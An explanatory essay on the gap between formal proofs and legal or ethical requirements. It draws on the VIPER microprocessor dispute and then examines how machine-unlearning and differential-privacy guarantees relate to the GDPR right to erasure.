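# When formal safety guarantees are offered to meet legal and ethical requirements they do not capture

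## What does it mean to offer a proof as compliance?

A formal guarantee is a statement about a system that somebody has proved mathematically under stated assumptions. Computer scientists have produced such proofs for microprocessors, compilers and small operating systems, and more recently for AI systems. The proofs appeal to anyone who has to satisfy a regulator because a test samples only some of a system's behaviour, while a theorem covers every case its assumptions allow. But laws and moral demands concern the world. They require, for example, that a person's data be gone, that a car not hit a pedestrian, or that a viewer be able to tell when a machine made a picture. Since a theorem is about a mathematical object, whoever offers one as compliance is also claiming, often without saying so, that the proved property amounts to what the law requires.

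In AI, this claim arises in at least three areas. Proofs about machine unlearning (changing a trained model so that it resembles one trained without certain data) are offered to meet the right to erasure. Proofs that small changes to an input cannot alter a model's prediction are offered to meet safety requirements, and theorems about watermarks (hidden signals in generated content) are offered to meet a duty to mark that content. Some researchers have gone further and tried to prove directly that a technique meets a legal standard. The pattern predates these cases, and an early example comes from computer hardware.

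### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a 32-bit chip called VIPER, short for "verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability". The sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts its history in *Knowing Machines*. The designers wanted a processor for systems in which a fault could kill, and they had a good argument for proof. Testing cannot cover every combination of inputs and internal states, and installing three copies of a chip does not help if all three share a design flaw. In 1986 a government advisory council suggested that proof should eventually become mandatory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people.

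RSRE could not prove in one step that the chip's logic gates met the specification, so it described VIPER at four levels. The top level specified how each instruction should change the registers and memory. The second gave the steps of executing an instruction, the third modelled the chip's main components, and the fourth described the gates in enough detail to control the equipment that makes the chips. If each level matched the one above, the gates would match the specification.

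By 1991 only one link had a complete formal proof. In *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor*, Avra Cohn (1987) used a theorem-proving program to connect the top two levels. The proof took six months and more than a million inference steps. An RSRE designer had already proved the same link by hand in three weeks, but Cohn's work exposed errors in the lower of the two descriptions that invalidated the hand proof. The errors never reached the chips. In *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, Cohn (1988) reported an attempt to join the top level directly to the component model. That proof was only partly complete, and the chip was already on sale. For the lowest link RSRE relied on simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns, and nobody proved that the patterns covered every case.

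Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, quote a simpler claim made to buyers in a 1988 advertisement by Digby Dyke, managing director of Charter Technologies, a small English firm that had licensed parts of the technology. Dyke presented VIPER as the first microprocessor on the market to come with a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". This was a claim about a physical object, and it was stronger than anything RSRE had set out to prove. The same spring, a defence minister told Parliament that VIPER would probably go into critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

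Brock and Hunt, who reviewed the work for NASA, concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". Their employer was developing its own verified processor, which gave them a stake in the conclusion, but VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, conceded much of their point in his foreword to the report. He remained confident in the design but accepted that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a mathematical proof of any physical device.

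The first commercial user outside defence was Teknis, an Australian company building a control system for railway crossings. In July 1990 it threatened legal action for misrepresentation, according to a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990) passed on to other researchers in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. The article quotes Cohn's warning that such claims "could have catastrophic results" if people took them to rule out design failure. The ministry replied that it all depended on how one interpreted the words. Charter complained that it had not seen Cohn's findings until a year after RSRE received them.

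In January 1991 Charter took the ministry to the High Court, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry fought the case, but Charter went into liquidation before it could be heard, so no court ever ruled on what "proof" means when a seller uses the word. How much Charter lost because of the claim is also unclear, since MacKenzie notes that VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses and that customers preferred chips they already knew. Nobody had found a bug in the design, as a minister told Parliament in May 1991 (Hansard, 1991). The minister acknowledged that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved" and confirmed that no safety-critical system under the ministry's control used it.

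### Requirement, specification and world

The litigation was about whether the proof was finished. Cohn had raised another objection, which a finished proof would not have answered. Paulson's (2018) memoir of a Cambridge pioneer of hardware verification, *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994), 28 February 1948*, quotes Cohn's view that verification compares two models, and that these bear "an uncheckable and possibly imperfect relation" to the design people intended and to the device they built. Gordon's method represents a circuit as a logical formula. Paulson gives the example of a wire from power to ground, which becomes the formula 1 = 0. Anything follows from a contradiction, so this circuit satisfies every specification, even though the physical circuit would burn.

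VIPER's specification also omitted things its users needed. Brock and Hunt found that it did not cover resetting the machine or what happens when the memory fails to respond, although halting in that case was one of the chip's safety features. It also did not mention signed numbers, so a programmer who wanted to prove that a VIPER program correctly added two signed integers would have lacked the necessary definitions. Even a complete chain of proofs from the specification down to the gates would not have resolved these omissions.

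The software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave supplied the vocabulary for this in the 1990s. A requirement, R, is a condition that somebody wants to hold in the world. A specification, S, is a property of the machine, and it is the thing a proof can address. Between them stand the world assumptions, W: facts about users, surroundings, data and attackers. The machine delivers what people wanted only if

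W and S together entail R.

A proof that the machine satisfies S is only one part of showing that R is met. Someone still has to show that W is true and that W and S together imply R.

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, explains that the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The officers on duty discounted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Roughly in Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement R was that the station should report an attack only when missiles were on their way, the specification S was that the computer should report one when the radar echoes fitted a certain pattern, and the assumption W was that only missiles produce such echoes. W was false because the moon produced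 them too. Nobody had proved the program correct, but a proof would not have prevented the false alarm, because the program could satisfy S and still report an attack when the moon rose.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued that a proof of correctness shows only that a program agrees with its specification. Engineers first model the problem, keeping some features of the world and dropping the rest, and then write both the program and the specification in terms of that model. The proof doesn't show that the model fits the world. Smith thought the word "correctness" was somewhere between misleading and immoral for this, and proposed "relative consistency" instead.

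A specification can also fail to capture what its own writer wanted. Smith imagines a program that factors a number C into A and B, with the specification that A times B equals C. A programmer proves that the program meets the specification, enters 14, and gets back 1 and 14. This output satisfies the specification, so the proof is correct, but it doesn't help anyone who wanted 2 and 7.

The engineers should have put the moon in the model, and a better model does leave less to W, but something always remains outside it. When operators first recognised the moon problem, their attempt to override the alarm failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. Smith still thought proofs were worth attempting, because the attempt forces people to state exactly what they are assuming, which exposes many bugs. RSRE's gate-level checks, which fell short of a proof, also caught errors in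 early VIPER designs that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed.

Later work has made the assumptions easier to see without removing them. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys research on computer-controlled physical systems such as robots and vehicles. It states the rule much as Jackson and Zave did, that a guarantee about a model extends to the deployed system if the assumptions linking the two are true. The survey extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers. The papers often described their assumptions about sensors and perception too loosely to test, and seldom spelled out those about neural networks, so a reader could not tell whether a guarantee applied to a particular machine.

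*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) reports a far more thorough proof than VIPER's, for an open-source Microsoft chip with built-in security features. Yet its claim is more modest, and it warns that no such work should claim a deployed processor is correct in any absolute sense. An overstated claim does little harm in an academic setting. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) sees the danger in manufacturers who advertise a critical system as reliable because somebody has verified it.

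A proof almost fully discharges a duty in only one situation, when the rule requires the proof itself. MacKenzie describes two such rules. From 1983 the US Department of Defense reserved its highest security rating for computer systems with a mathematical proof that the design fitted a formal model of security. In April 1991, three months after Charter went to court, the British ministry issued an interim standard requiring proof that the programs most crucial to safety correctly implement their specifications. Under rules like these, the regulator chooses S and is responsible if S was a poor choice. When a law requires erasure or safety, the developer has to choose S and defend that choice.

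### Six ways a true theorem can miss

A correctly proved theorem can still fail to meet a legal or ethical requirement. These failures fall into six rough kinds. Most of the examples here build on ones in Smith.

1. The theorem concerns the wrong object. An engineer can certify every beam in a hospital, and the operating-room door may still be too narrow for a bed.
2. It covers too narrow a range of cases. Traffic lights timed for cars can turn green for the cross traffic while a tractor is only half-way over the junction.
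3. It uses a threshold nobody has justified. A supplier can guarantee that a refrigerator stays below 6 °C, but it takes a study of food poisoning to show that 6 °C is cold enough.
4. It protects the wrong people. Lights that respond to the metal in a vehicle serve drivers well and leave cyclists waiting at red.
5. It holds for the mathematics but not for the running system. A compound-interest problem has one answer in algebra; MacKenzie reports that four types of calculator gave four, ranging from about $293,500 to $334,900.
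6. It shows a result where the law asks for a procedure, or the reverse. Overwhelming evidence of guilt does not replace a trial, and a restaurant with flawless inspection records can still serve bad fish.

The kinds overlap, and one proof can fail in several of these ways at once.

### Indistinguishability and differential privacy

Many guarantees about data take the same mathematical form. They compare two situations, such as a model trained with one person's records and a model trained without them, and bound how different the results can look. Because training involves chance, each situation gives a probability distribution over possible outcomes rather than a single outcome. Call the two distributions P and Q. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set of outcomes E,

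P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ,

and the same holds with P and Q swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which leaves room for rare outcomes that break the ratio. Smaller values make the situations harder to tell apart. When both are zero, the distributions are identical.

A procedure that takes in a dataset and produces a result is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ only by the presence of one person's data, the two distributions of results are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

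When δ = 0, ε limits how sure an observer can become that Anna's data was used. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that her data was used or not, and then sees the result. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the result's probabilities with and without her data, which is at most e^ε. For ε = 1 this is about 2.72, so odds of 1 to 1 can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 2.72/3.72, or about 73%.

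This holds whatever else the observer knows and however much computing power they have, so W has to cover less than usual. But the guarantee is narrower than the everyday word "privacy" suggests. If a survey finds that smokers in Anna's town fall ill more often, an insurer can raise Anna's premium whether or not she took part. Differential privacy limits only how much her own answers add to what an observer can learn. It also leaves open which ε to choose, and no theorem can determine whether 73% is low enough.

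### Why "reasonable" resists a definition

A lawyer asked about the 73% would probably want to know whether it was reasonable in the circumstances. Legal requirements rely heavily on words like "reasonable", "appropriate" and "adequate". Smith's example of a contract for refrigerators suggests why, though to a mathematician such words can look like unfinished drafting. The buyer writes that the machine must keep its interior between 3 and 6 °C, use no more than 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. These terms don't exclude a cold plastic bag, or a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens. More clauses would help, but there is no natural point at which to stop adding them. Strict clauses also start to rule out good machines, because even a good refrigerator will go out of the temperature range if a customer puts a working toaster inside. According to Smith, contracts work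 because people read them against a background of common sense that nobody could write out in full.

What counts as reasonable depends on the facts, so a speed that is reasonable on a dry road is reckless in fog. It also changes over time, because skipping a precaution becomes harder to excuse as better precautions get cheaper. And people usually judge whether conduct was reasonable afterwards, when they know what happened. A proof, by contrast, needs the cases it covers and the standard for passing to be fixed beforehand. Li and colleagues met the same difficulty in technical work. They excluded assumptions like "the environment behaves reasonably" from their survey because nothing could count as violating them.

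A developer can always replace a word in the law with a number. That may be sensible, but it is a judgement about what the law means, and someone has to make it before anything can be proved. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must prove that each action complies with a formal contract before taking it. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent and wants a suitable hotel. The contract requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an AI model and prompt that both sides agreed on at signing. The system can enforce this requirement without exception, but Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot fix a contract that specifies the wrong thing. They want a named party to be responsible for each assumption behind a guarantee.

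## What does the right to erasure ask, and what does an unlearning proof show?

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but it doesn't define erasure. This hardly matters for a row in a database, because everyone can agree on when it is gone. A trained model instead has millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training, and one person's record may slightly change many of them. A developer who wants to prove that Alice's data has gone from a model must first choose a mathematical definition of erasure. Computer scientists have proposed several, which disagree even about cases as simple as a public noticeboard.

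### Article 17, element by element

The right belongs to the person the data concerns (the "data subject"), and the duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Article 17 of the regulation (EUR-Lex) covers "personal data concerning him or her". Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the right covers data about Alice whether she or somebody else supplied it.

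Alice can't have data erased just because she would like it gone. She needs one of six grounds:

- the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
- she withdraws her consent, and the controller has no other legal basis;
- she objects to the processing, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue (if the purpose is direct marketing, her objection is enough);
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
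- another law requires the controller to erase it;
- the controller collected it while offering an online service to a child.

A developer that scraped the web usually relies on its own "legitimate interests" rather than consent. Alice would then have to object for reasons specific to her situation, and the developer could still keep the data if it demonstrated compelling grounds that override her interests.

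Even if Alice has a ground for erasure, one of five exceptions may apply. The controller can keep her data to the extent it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archives, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair, or for legal claims. Facts about a model's parameters can't settle whether a newspaper needs to keep Alice's name in an old article, which is a question about the press and the public. An unlearning theorem becomes relevant only after someone has decided that the data must be erased.

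The controller must then erase the data "without undue delay". Under Article 12, it must tell Alice what it has done within one month, though it can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. If it refuses, it has a month to give its reasons and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court.

Besides erasing its own copy, the controller has to notify others. Article 19 requires it to tell every recipient to whom it disclosed the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to name those recipients to Alice if she asks. If it made the data public, Article 17(2) also requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that she wants links and copies erased.

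Many organisations struggle to erase personal data even before a trained model is involved, and even a perfect proof about a model would not fix those problems. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, made erasure the subject of a joint investigation in 2025. In the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), 32 authorities reported on 764 controllers, and almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. Half of the authorities raised concerns about back-ups, which many controllers left out of erasure by default without giving a reason. One authority found it hard to say whether a controller that deleted data in stages over long periods was acting "without undue delay". Some organisations also claimed to anonymise data instead of deleting it, but only masked part of it.

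### When does a model hold personal data?

Article 17 applies to a model only if the model itself holds personal data. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a finished model ever does. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model. Information about people can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model built to imitate one person's voice can never count as anonymous. For other models, regulators should assess how likely it is that someone could extract a person's data directly from the model, and how likely it is that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The model is anonymous only if both likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the training data.

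Regulators must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Two companies with identical parameters could therefore get different answers if one keeps the model for its employees and the other publishes it.

Proofs are relevant to this assessment. The EDPB names differential privacy as a technique regulators should look for, and wants controllers to document a model's theoretical resistance to re-identification. It also warns that no single item on its list is conclusive, and that withstanding known attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks. The opinion sets no value for ε. If a developer offers a proof with ε = 1, an observer's confidence can rise from 50% to 73%, and the developer would still have to argue that this is insignificant.

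If the argument succeeds, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, so Alice has nothing in it to erase. If it fails, Article 17 applies, and the developer may have to notify other companies that deploy the model. The board also suggests letting people report when a model reproduces their data, so that the developer can try unlearning techniques. It lists this as an extra measure that can help a developer justify relying on legitimate interests, which does not amount to accepting unlearning as erasure.

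### Must a developer retrain?

The most thorough way to remove Alice from a model is to delete the model, take her data out of the training set and retrain on the rest. Shrishak considers this effective, and practical for small models, in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report that the EDPB commissioned but did not adopt as its own position. Retraining is very expensive for large models, and it requires the developer to have kept the training data.

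The French regulator, CNIL, gives developers two possible reasons not to erase a person's data from a model. The first is that a controller generally cannot identify a particular person within a model today (CNIL, quoted in Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, *Models in the dark*, 2026). Article 11 of the GDPR suspends the right to erasure if the controller can demonstrate this, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. The controller also does not have to collect or keep identifying information merely to comply with the regulation. According to CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights*, it does not have to keep its training data for future requests either. Graßhoff and colleagues find the reasoning plausible under current law but warn that a broad reading would create a dangerous loophole.

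However, CNIL expects developers of generative models to set up procedures for querying the model to see what it has memorised, as PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports. If they can find Alice in the training data but not in the model, they must tell her that the model may have memorised her data.

The other reason is the cost of retraining, which leads CNIL to hold that "the request for erasure may in principle be rejected". In its public announcement, *AI and GDPR*, CNIL is more cautious, saying that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty may justify a refusal "in some cases". Graßhoff and colleagues quote the opposing view of Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that Article 17 gives a legal basis for demanding full retraining and that full compliance requires it. Their reason is that full retraining is the only unlearning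 method with a proven guarantee.

The wording of Article 17 favours Juliussen and colleagues. Cost appears in the duty to inform other controllers, and disproportionate effort appears in Article 19, but neither is among the five exceptions to erasure itself. CNIL can point to the developer's freedom to conduct a business, which the GDPR's preamble recognises, and to the EDPB's advice that regulators weigh technical and financial feasibility when they choose a corrective measure. But that advice is about what a regulator should order after finding an infringement, not about Alice's own request. A court could well read Article 17 more strictly than CNIL does.

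The argument for full retraining overstates what a guarantee requires, because some cheaper methods retrain only part of a model and carry the same guarantee. If a developer could have used one, the claim that erasure costs too much is also harder to defend. In practice, CNIL accepts a compromise in which developers periodically retrain to handle many requests at once, then give users the updated model. It also discusses filtering a model's output, though this leaves the parameters unchanged.

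### California's deletion right and orders to destroy models

California's equivalent right to deletion, in section 1798.105 of its Civil Code, covers only personal information that a business collected from the consumer, whereas Article 17 covers data about a person from any source.

American regulators have also required companies to delete more than individual records. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts and then kept them. The order required Everalbum to delete those photos and the facial-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement.

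European regulators can reach a similar result. The EDPB advises that if a model was trained unlawfully, regulators may order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, and a regulator can consider whether retraining would remedy the violation.

These orders have a different aim from an individual's erasure request. They respond to the developer's misconduct by taking away the model, and with it what the developer gained. A theorem showing that the model barely depends on any one user would not address that gain, because a model can depend very little on each user and still depend entirely on their combined data. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026), in *Forget Me Not?*, want regulators to match the remedy to the harm, from targeted unlearning to destruction of the model. They worry that an incomplete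 technical fix could replace accountability.

### Exact unlearning and sharded retraining

Full retraining supplies the standard against which researchers measure everything cheaper. Let D be the training data, z Alice's record and D∖z the data without it. The training procedure A turns a dataset into a model. An unlearning procedure U takes the trained model, the dataset and the record, and returns a new model. Unlearning is exact if, for every set E of possible models,

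P(U(A(D), D, z) ∈ E) = P(A(D∖z) ∈ E).

Because training involves chance, unlearning must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would, rather than match one particular retrained model.

The best-known way to achieve this without retraining everything is SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". It works only if the developer adopts it before training:

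1. Divide the data into separate parts, or shards, so that each record is in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. To save more work later, divide each shard into slices, add them to the training one at a time, and save a copy of the model before adding each slice.
3. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
4. When Alice asks for erasure, find her shard and slice. Go back to the copy saved before her slice entered the training, delete her record, and train again from there. Discard the later copies, which her record influenced.

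Suppose a company splits a million records into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains a separate model on each. Alice's record influenced only one model, so the company can keep the other 19. If her record is in the eighth of her shard's ten slices, the company resumes training without it from the copy saved after the seventh. The unlearning is exact because the new model comes from the same random process as one that never had her record.

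Sharding saves less retraining when requests are scattered. Twenty requests spread at random over 20 shards will affect about 13 of them on average. Shrishak suggests grouping the records most likely to attract requests, so that fewer shards need retraining. Sharding can also make the combined system less accurate than a single large model, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. The guarantee does not cover any such loss of accuracy, because it compares the system only with a retrained version of the same sharded system.

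SISA also depends on the developer keeping the training data and knowing where each record is. A developer who deletes identifiers to protect privacy, as CNIL's advice on identification permits, may then be unable to find a record it needs to unlearn.

### Certified removal

Much of the research on unlearning avoids retraining even a shard. It adjusts the existing model to reduce the influence of the deleted data, which is cheaper but may leave some influence behind. Certified removal is the version that comes with a proven limit on what remains. It requires that, for every set E of possible models,

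P(U(A(D), D, z) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖z) ∈ E) + δ,

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. This is (ε, δ)-indistinguishability again, but differential privacy compares training with Alice's record to training without it. Certified removal compares training with her record and then unlearning it to training without it. If ε and δ are both zero, the removal is exact.

In a model with a single parameter, for example, the developer can use a quick correction to estimate what the parameter would have been without Alice's data, then prove that the estimate lies within 0.01 of the value retraining would give. The developer adds random noise to the estimate, and adds the same kind of noise whenever it trains a model normally. Suppose the noise follows a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak) with a scale of 0.01. Shifting that curve by 0.01 changes the probability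 of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(0.01/0.01) = e. The removal therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0.

Proving the 0.01 bound is harder than adding the noise. Mathematicians can derive such bounds for some simple models, where training always converges to the same best solution. Training a deep neural network can lead to many different solutions, as Shrishak points out, so nobody can easily say which one it would have reached without Alice's data. Errors can also add up. After ten deletions the estimate might be off by 0.1, and the same noise would then guarantee only ε = 10. To avoid this, the developer has to add more noise from the start or retrain from scratch once the total error reaches the allowed limit.

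Article 17 does not mention an allowance for data that remains. The best legal argument for certified removal relies on the EDPB's test for anonymity. If what remains gives nobody a realistic way to learn about Alice, it may no longer be personal data. The developer would have to connect ε and δ to that test, which the theorem does not do. Hutson and colleagues would still use exact or certified methods for legally significant requests, because these stronger methods leave a record that a company can defend in an audit. They would use filters for everyday safety.

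### Deletion as confidentiality and deletion as control

Exact unlearning and certified removal both assume that a developer collects a dataset and trains a model on it. Most services that hold personal data also store files, show posts to other users and publish statistics. Two other definitions cover anything a controller does with data.

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan proposed the stricter definition, deletion-as-confidentiality, in 2020. Under it, once Alice's data has been deleted, nobody should be able to tell whether she asked for erasure or never used the service. The test covers the service's memory and everything other people saw along the way, with a small allowance for error. The service must therefore keep her data secret from everyone else even if she never asks for erasure.

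In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2023), Cohen, Smith and colleagues object that this rules out services that exist to show people's data to others. Alice, for example, would have no reason to post a message on a public noticeboard if nobody else could read it. Their alternative, deletion-as-control, lets a controller use her data freely until she asks for erasure. After that, the controller's memory and behaviour must not depend on her data, except where the data has already affected what other people do.

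To test this, they compare two runs of the same system. In the real run, Alice and everyone else use the service, Alice asks for erasure, and the controller processes her request. In the imaginary run, Alice is absent, but everyone else sends exactly the same messages as before. The controller also makes random choices, like coin tosses, and a procedure called a simulator may pick a new set of them for the imaginary run. The controller satisfies (ε, δ)-deletion-as-control if some simulator always meets two conditions:

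- the new random choices are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from ordinary ones;
- with probability at least 1 − δ, the controller's memory ends up exactly the same in both runs.

The controller must have a plausible explanation for its current memory that leaves Alice out. For example, suppose a phone directory also counts how many people have used it. The true count is 101, including Alice, but the directory adds random noise of −3 and stores 98. When Alice asks for erasure, the directory deletes her phone number and leaves the 98 unchanged. Without her, the count would have been 100, and noise of −2 would also have given 98. Noise of −2 is about as likely as −3, so the directory could plausibly have stored 98 without Alice. If it had stored the exact count of 101, there would be no such explanation, because the exact count without her is 100.

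Cohen and colleagues try the definitions on four systems:

- **Private cloud storage**, where only Alice can download her files. Deletion-as-confidentiality suits this system. It also satisfies deletion-as-control if it deletes her files and its memory shows no sign that they were ever there. An empty slot between two other users' files would be such a sign.
- **A public noticeboard.** No version can satisfy deletion-as-confidentiality. It satisfies deletion-as-control by removing Alice's posts, again without leaving a gap in its memory.
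- **A model that a company trains once and publishes.** Definitions from research on machine unlearning apply only to this system. Confidentiality and control can both work here too.
- **A public phone directory with weekly usage statistics.** Confidentiality is impossible because strangers can look up Alice's number. The directory satisfies deletion-as-control if it removes her entry cleanly and protects the statistics with a strict form of differential privacy, which covers its internal memory as well as the published numbers.

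Their most surprising result is that if the company trains the published model with differential privacy and deletes the dataset afterwards, it can ignore every later deletion request and still satisfy deletion-as-control. As with the noisy count, Alice had so little effect on the model that other random choices during training could have produced it without her. The model never needs updating, and its accuracy does not fall as requests arrive. Exact unlearning, by contrast, requires any useful model to change once enough people have left.

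Shrishak draws the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. Differential privacy makes each person's contribution small but not zero, because a model cannot learn from data that contributes nothing. The report therefore recommends deleting the stored data at once and retraining the model after enough requests have accumulated. Counting requests makes sense because the protection weakens for groups. If ε is 0.1 for one person and δ is zero, the guarantee for a group of a hundred is ε = 10, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 22,000. But each of the hundred makes an individual claim under Article 17, and the limit for each is still 0.1. Whether that is enough depends on how a regulator reads "insignificant", not on which of the two definitions is used.

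Even if the company could leave the model unchanged after Alice's request, it would still owe her a reply within a month, and other copies of her data might remain. Cohen and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They say they wanted to capture more of the shape of erasure laws than earlier technical work had, without strictly following any particular law.

### Bob's messages

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on messages from its customers, including Alice and Bob. Alice's record contains her name, phone number and all her messages. One of Bob's messages gives Alice's full name and phone number to a friend. Alice asks for erasure, and the company accepts that she has a valid ground. It deletes her record and retrains the chatbot from scratch on the remaining data.

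The unlearning is exact, with ε and δ both equal to zero. But the remaining data includes Bob's message, and if the new model memorises that message, anyone who asks the chatbot for Alice's number may get it. The proof is still correct, because it concerns D∖z, and the company defined z as Alice's customer record. Article 17, however, concerns the data that relates to Alice, which includes her phone number wherever it appears. California's right covers what a business collected from the consumer, so it seems not to apply to Bob's message.

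Certified removal gives the same result as exact unlearning. Deletion-as-control does too, by design. Cohen and colleagues discuss a Bob who copies Alice's posts, and in their imaginary run without Alice, his messages stay the same. They regard this as unavoidable if a controller may use data freely before erasure. Under deletion-as-confidentiality, the result depends on how Bob got Alice's number. If he found it on her profile, the company violated the definition by showing him the profile. If she gave it to him at a party, he would have written the same message had she never been a customer, so the company satisfies the definition and the chatbot may still give out her number.

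The company could fix this by defining z differently. If z included every passage about Alice, exact retraining would remove Bob's sentence as well, and the mathematics would not change. But someone would have to find all those passages, including those that call her "my sister" or use a nickname. One controller in the EDPB's investigation believed that personal data in emails was outside the right to erasure by default, and a company with that belief would not look for such passages in emails. Someone would also have to consider Bob's interest in what he wrote. Replacing the digits might be enough, or an exception for freedom of expression might protect the whole message. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the proof establishes erasure only under the world assumption that z contains everything about Alice that the company has to erase.

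### The legal elements beside the definitions

| What the law requires | Exact unlearning | Certified removal | Deletion-as-confidentiality | Deletion-as-control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid ground and no exception | Takes this as settled | Takes this as settled | Takes this as settled, but requires secrecy even without a request | Takes this as settled |
| Covers all data concerning the person | Covers the records the developer selects | Covers the records the developer selects | Covers what came from Alice's own use of the service | Covers the same, except where it has already affected other people's messages |
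| Erasure | The model is as likely as after retraining without the records | The same, within (ε, δ) | The controller's memory and what others saw look as if Alice had never used the service, within a small error | The controller's memory has a plausible explanation without Alice, within (ε, δ) |
| Erasure without undue delay | No time limit | No time limit | No time limit | No time limit |
| Erasure from back-ups and other stored copies | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | Included, if the proof counts them as part of the controller's memory | Included, on the same condition |
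| Telling recipients and other controllers | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | No duty to tell anyone, because others should have learned nothing | No duty to tell anyone, and others may keep their copies |
| Ability to demonstrate compliance | Proof about the procedure, not about whether the developer ran it | The same, and someone must justify ε and δ | Proof about a mathematical description of the whole service | The same, and someone must justify ε and δ |

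## Where does an unlearned model still fall short of erasure?

Suppose the company that overlooked Bob's message now finds and deletes every passage about Alice, then retrains its chatbot from scratch. No method can do better by the standard researchers use. Yet the chatbot may produce facts about Alice, and replacing the old model with the new one may reveal things about her or other customers. If the company uses a cheaper method than retraining, the deleted material may still be in the model and may come back. Outsiders also have trouble checking what the company did, and other companies may hold models built on the old one.

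### Removal and suppression

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that people use the word "unlearning" for two different goals, and that achieving one does not achieve the other. Removal means taking data out of the training set, and usually retraining the model, so that the data cannot influence its parameters. Suppression means making a model less likely to output something, either through extra training or with a filter that checks answers before users see them.

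A filter that blocks Alice's phone number leaves the number in the model, and the company may have to keep a copy so that the filter can recognise it. If the number is removed from the model instead, the model might still generate it, because it has learned from other phone numbers what they look like. A user could also type in Alice's age and address and ask about her health, and the model might answer correctly from what it learned about similar people. Bogen and colleagues give an example from copyright. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because he appears in some personal photographs among them.

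In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which each record they planned to delete had several near-copies, such as slightly altered images. After deleting a picture and retraining an image model from scratch, they tried to reconstruct the picture from the model. They report that the picture's influence could persist because its near-copies were still in the training data. They call this incomplete unlearning. Under the definition of exact unlearning it is complete, since the model is what training without the record would have produced. The disagreement is about whether erasure concerns a person's record or what others can find out about that person.

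Article 17 may require only that the data be removed. Bogen and colleagues point out that if Alice objects because she never agreed to the use of her data, removing it may be enough, and inferences about her from other people's properly obtained data may be acceptable. Such an inference is easier to defend when it is a lucky guess at her phone number than when it is a correct statement about her health. California's regulators treat an inference as personal information when a business uses it to build a profile of someone.

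European law has also accepted suppression without removal. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to take certain links out of the results on its European sites, using measures that at least "seriously discourage" users there from reaching those links. The ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. But a court might expect more of a model's developer, who controls the model, than of a search engine that points to pages other people publish.

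### What a deletion can reveal

A company publishes the total salary of a small department, €520,000. When Alice asks for erasure, the company removes her record and publishes a new total of €470,000. Anyone who saw both totals knows that she earned €50,000. The company has still fully met the standard of perfect retraining, because €470,000 is the total it would have published if Alice had never been in the data. That standard does not cover what people can learn by comparing the new result with the old one.

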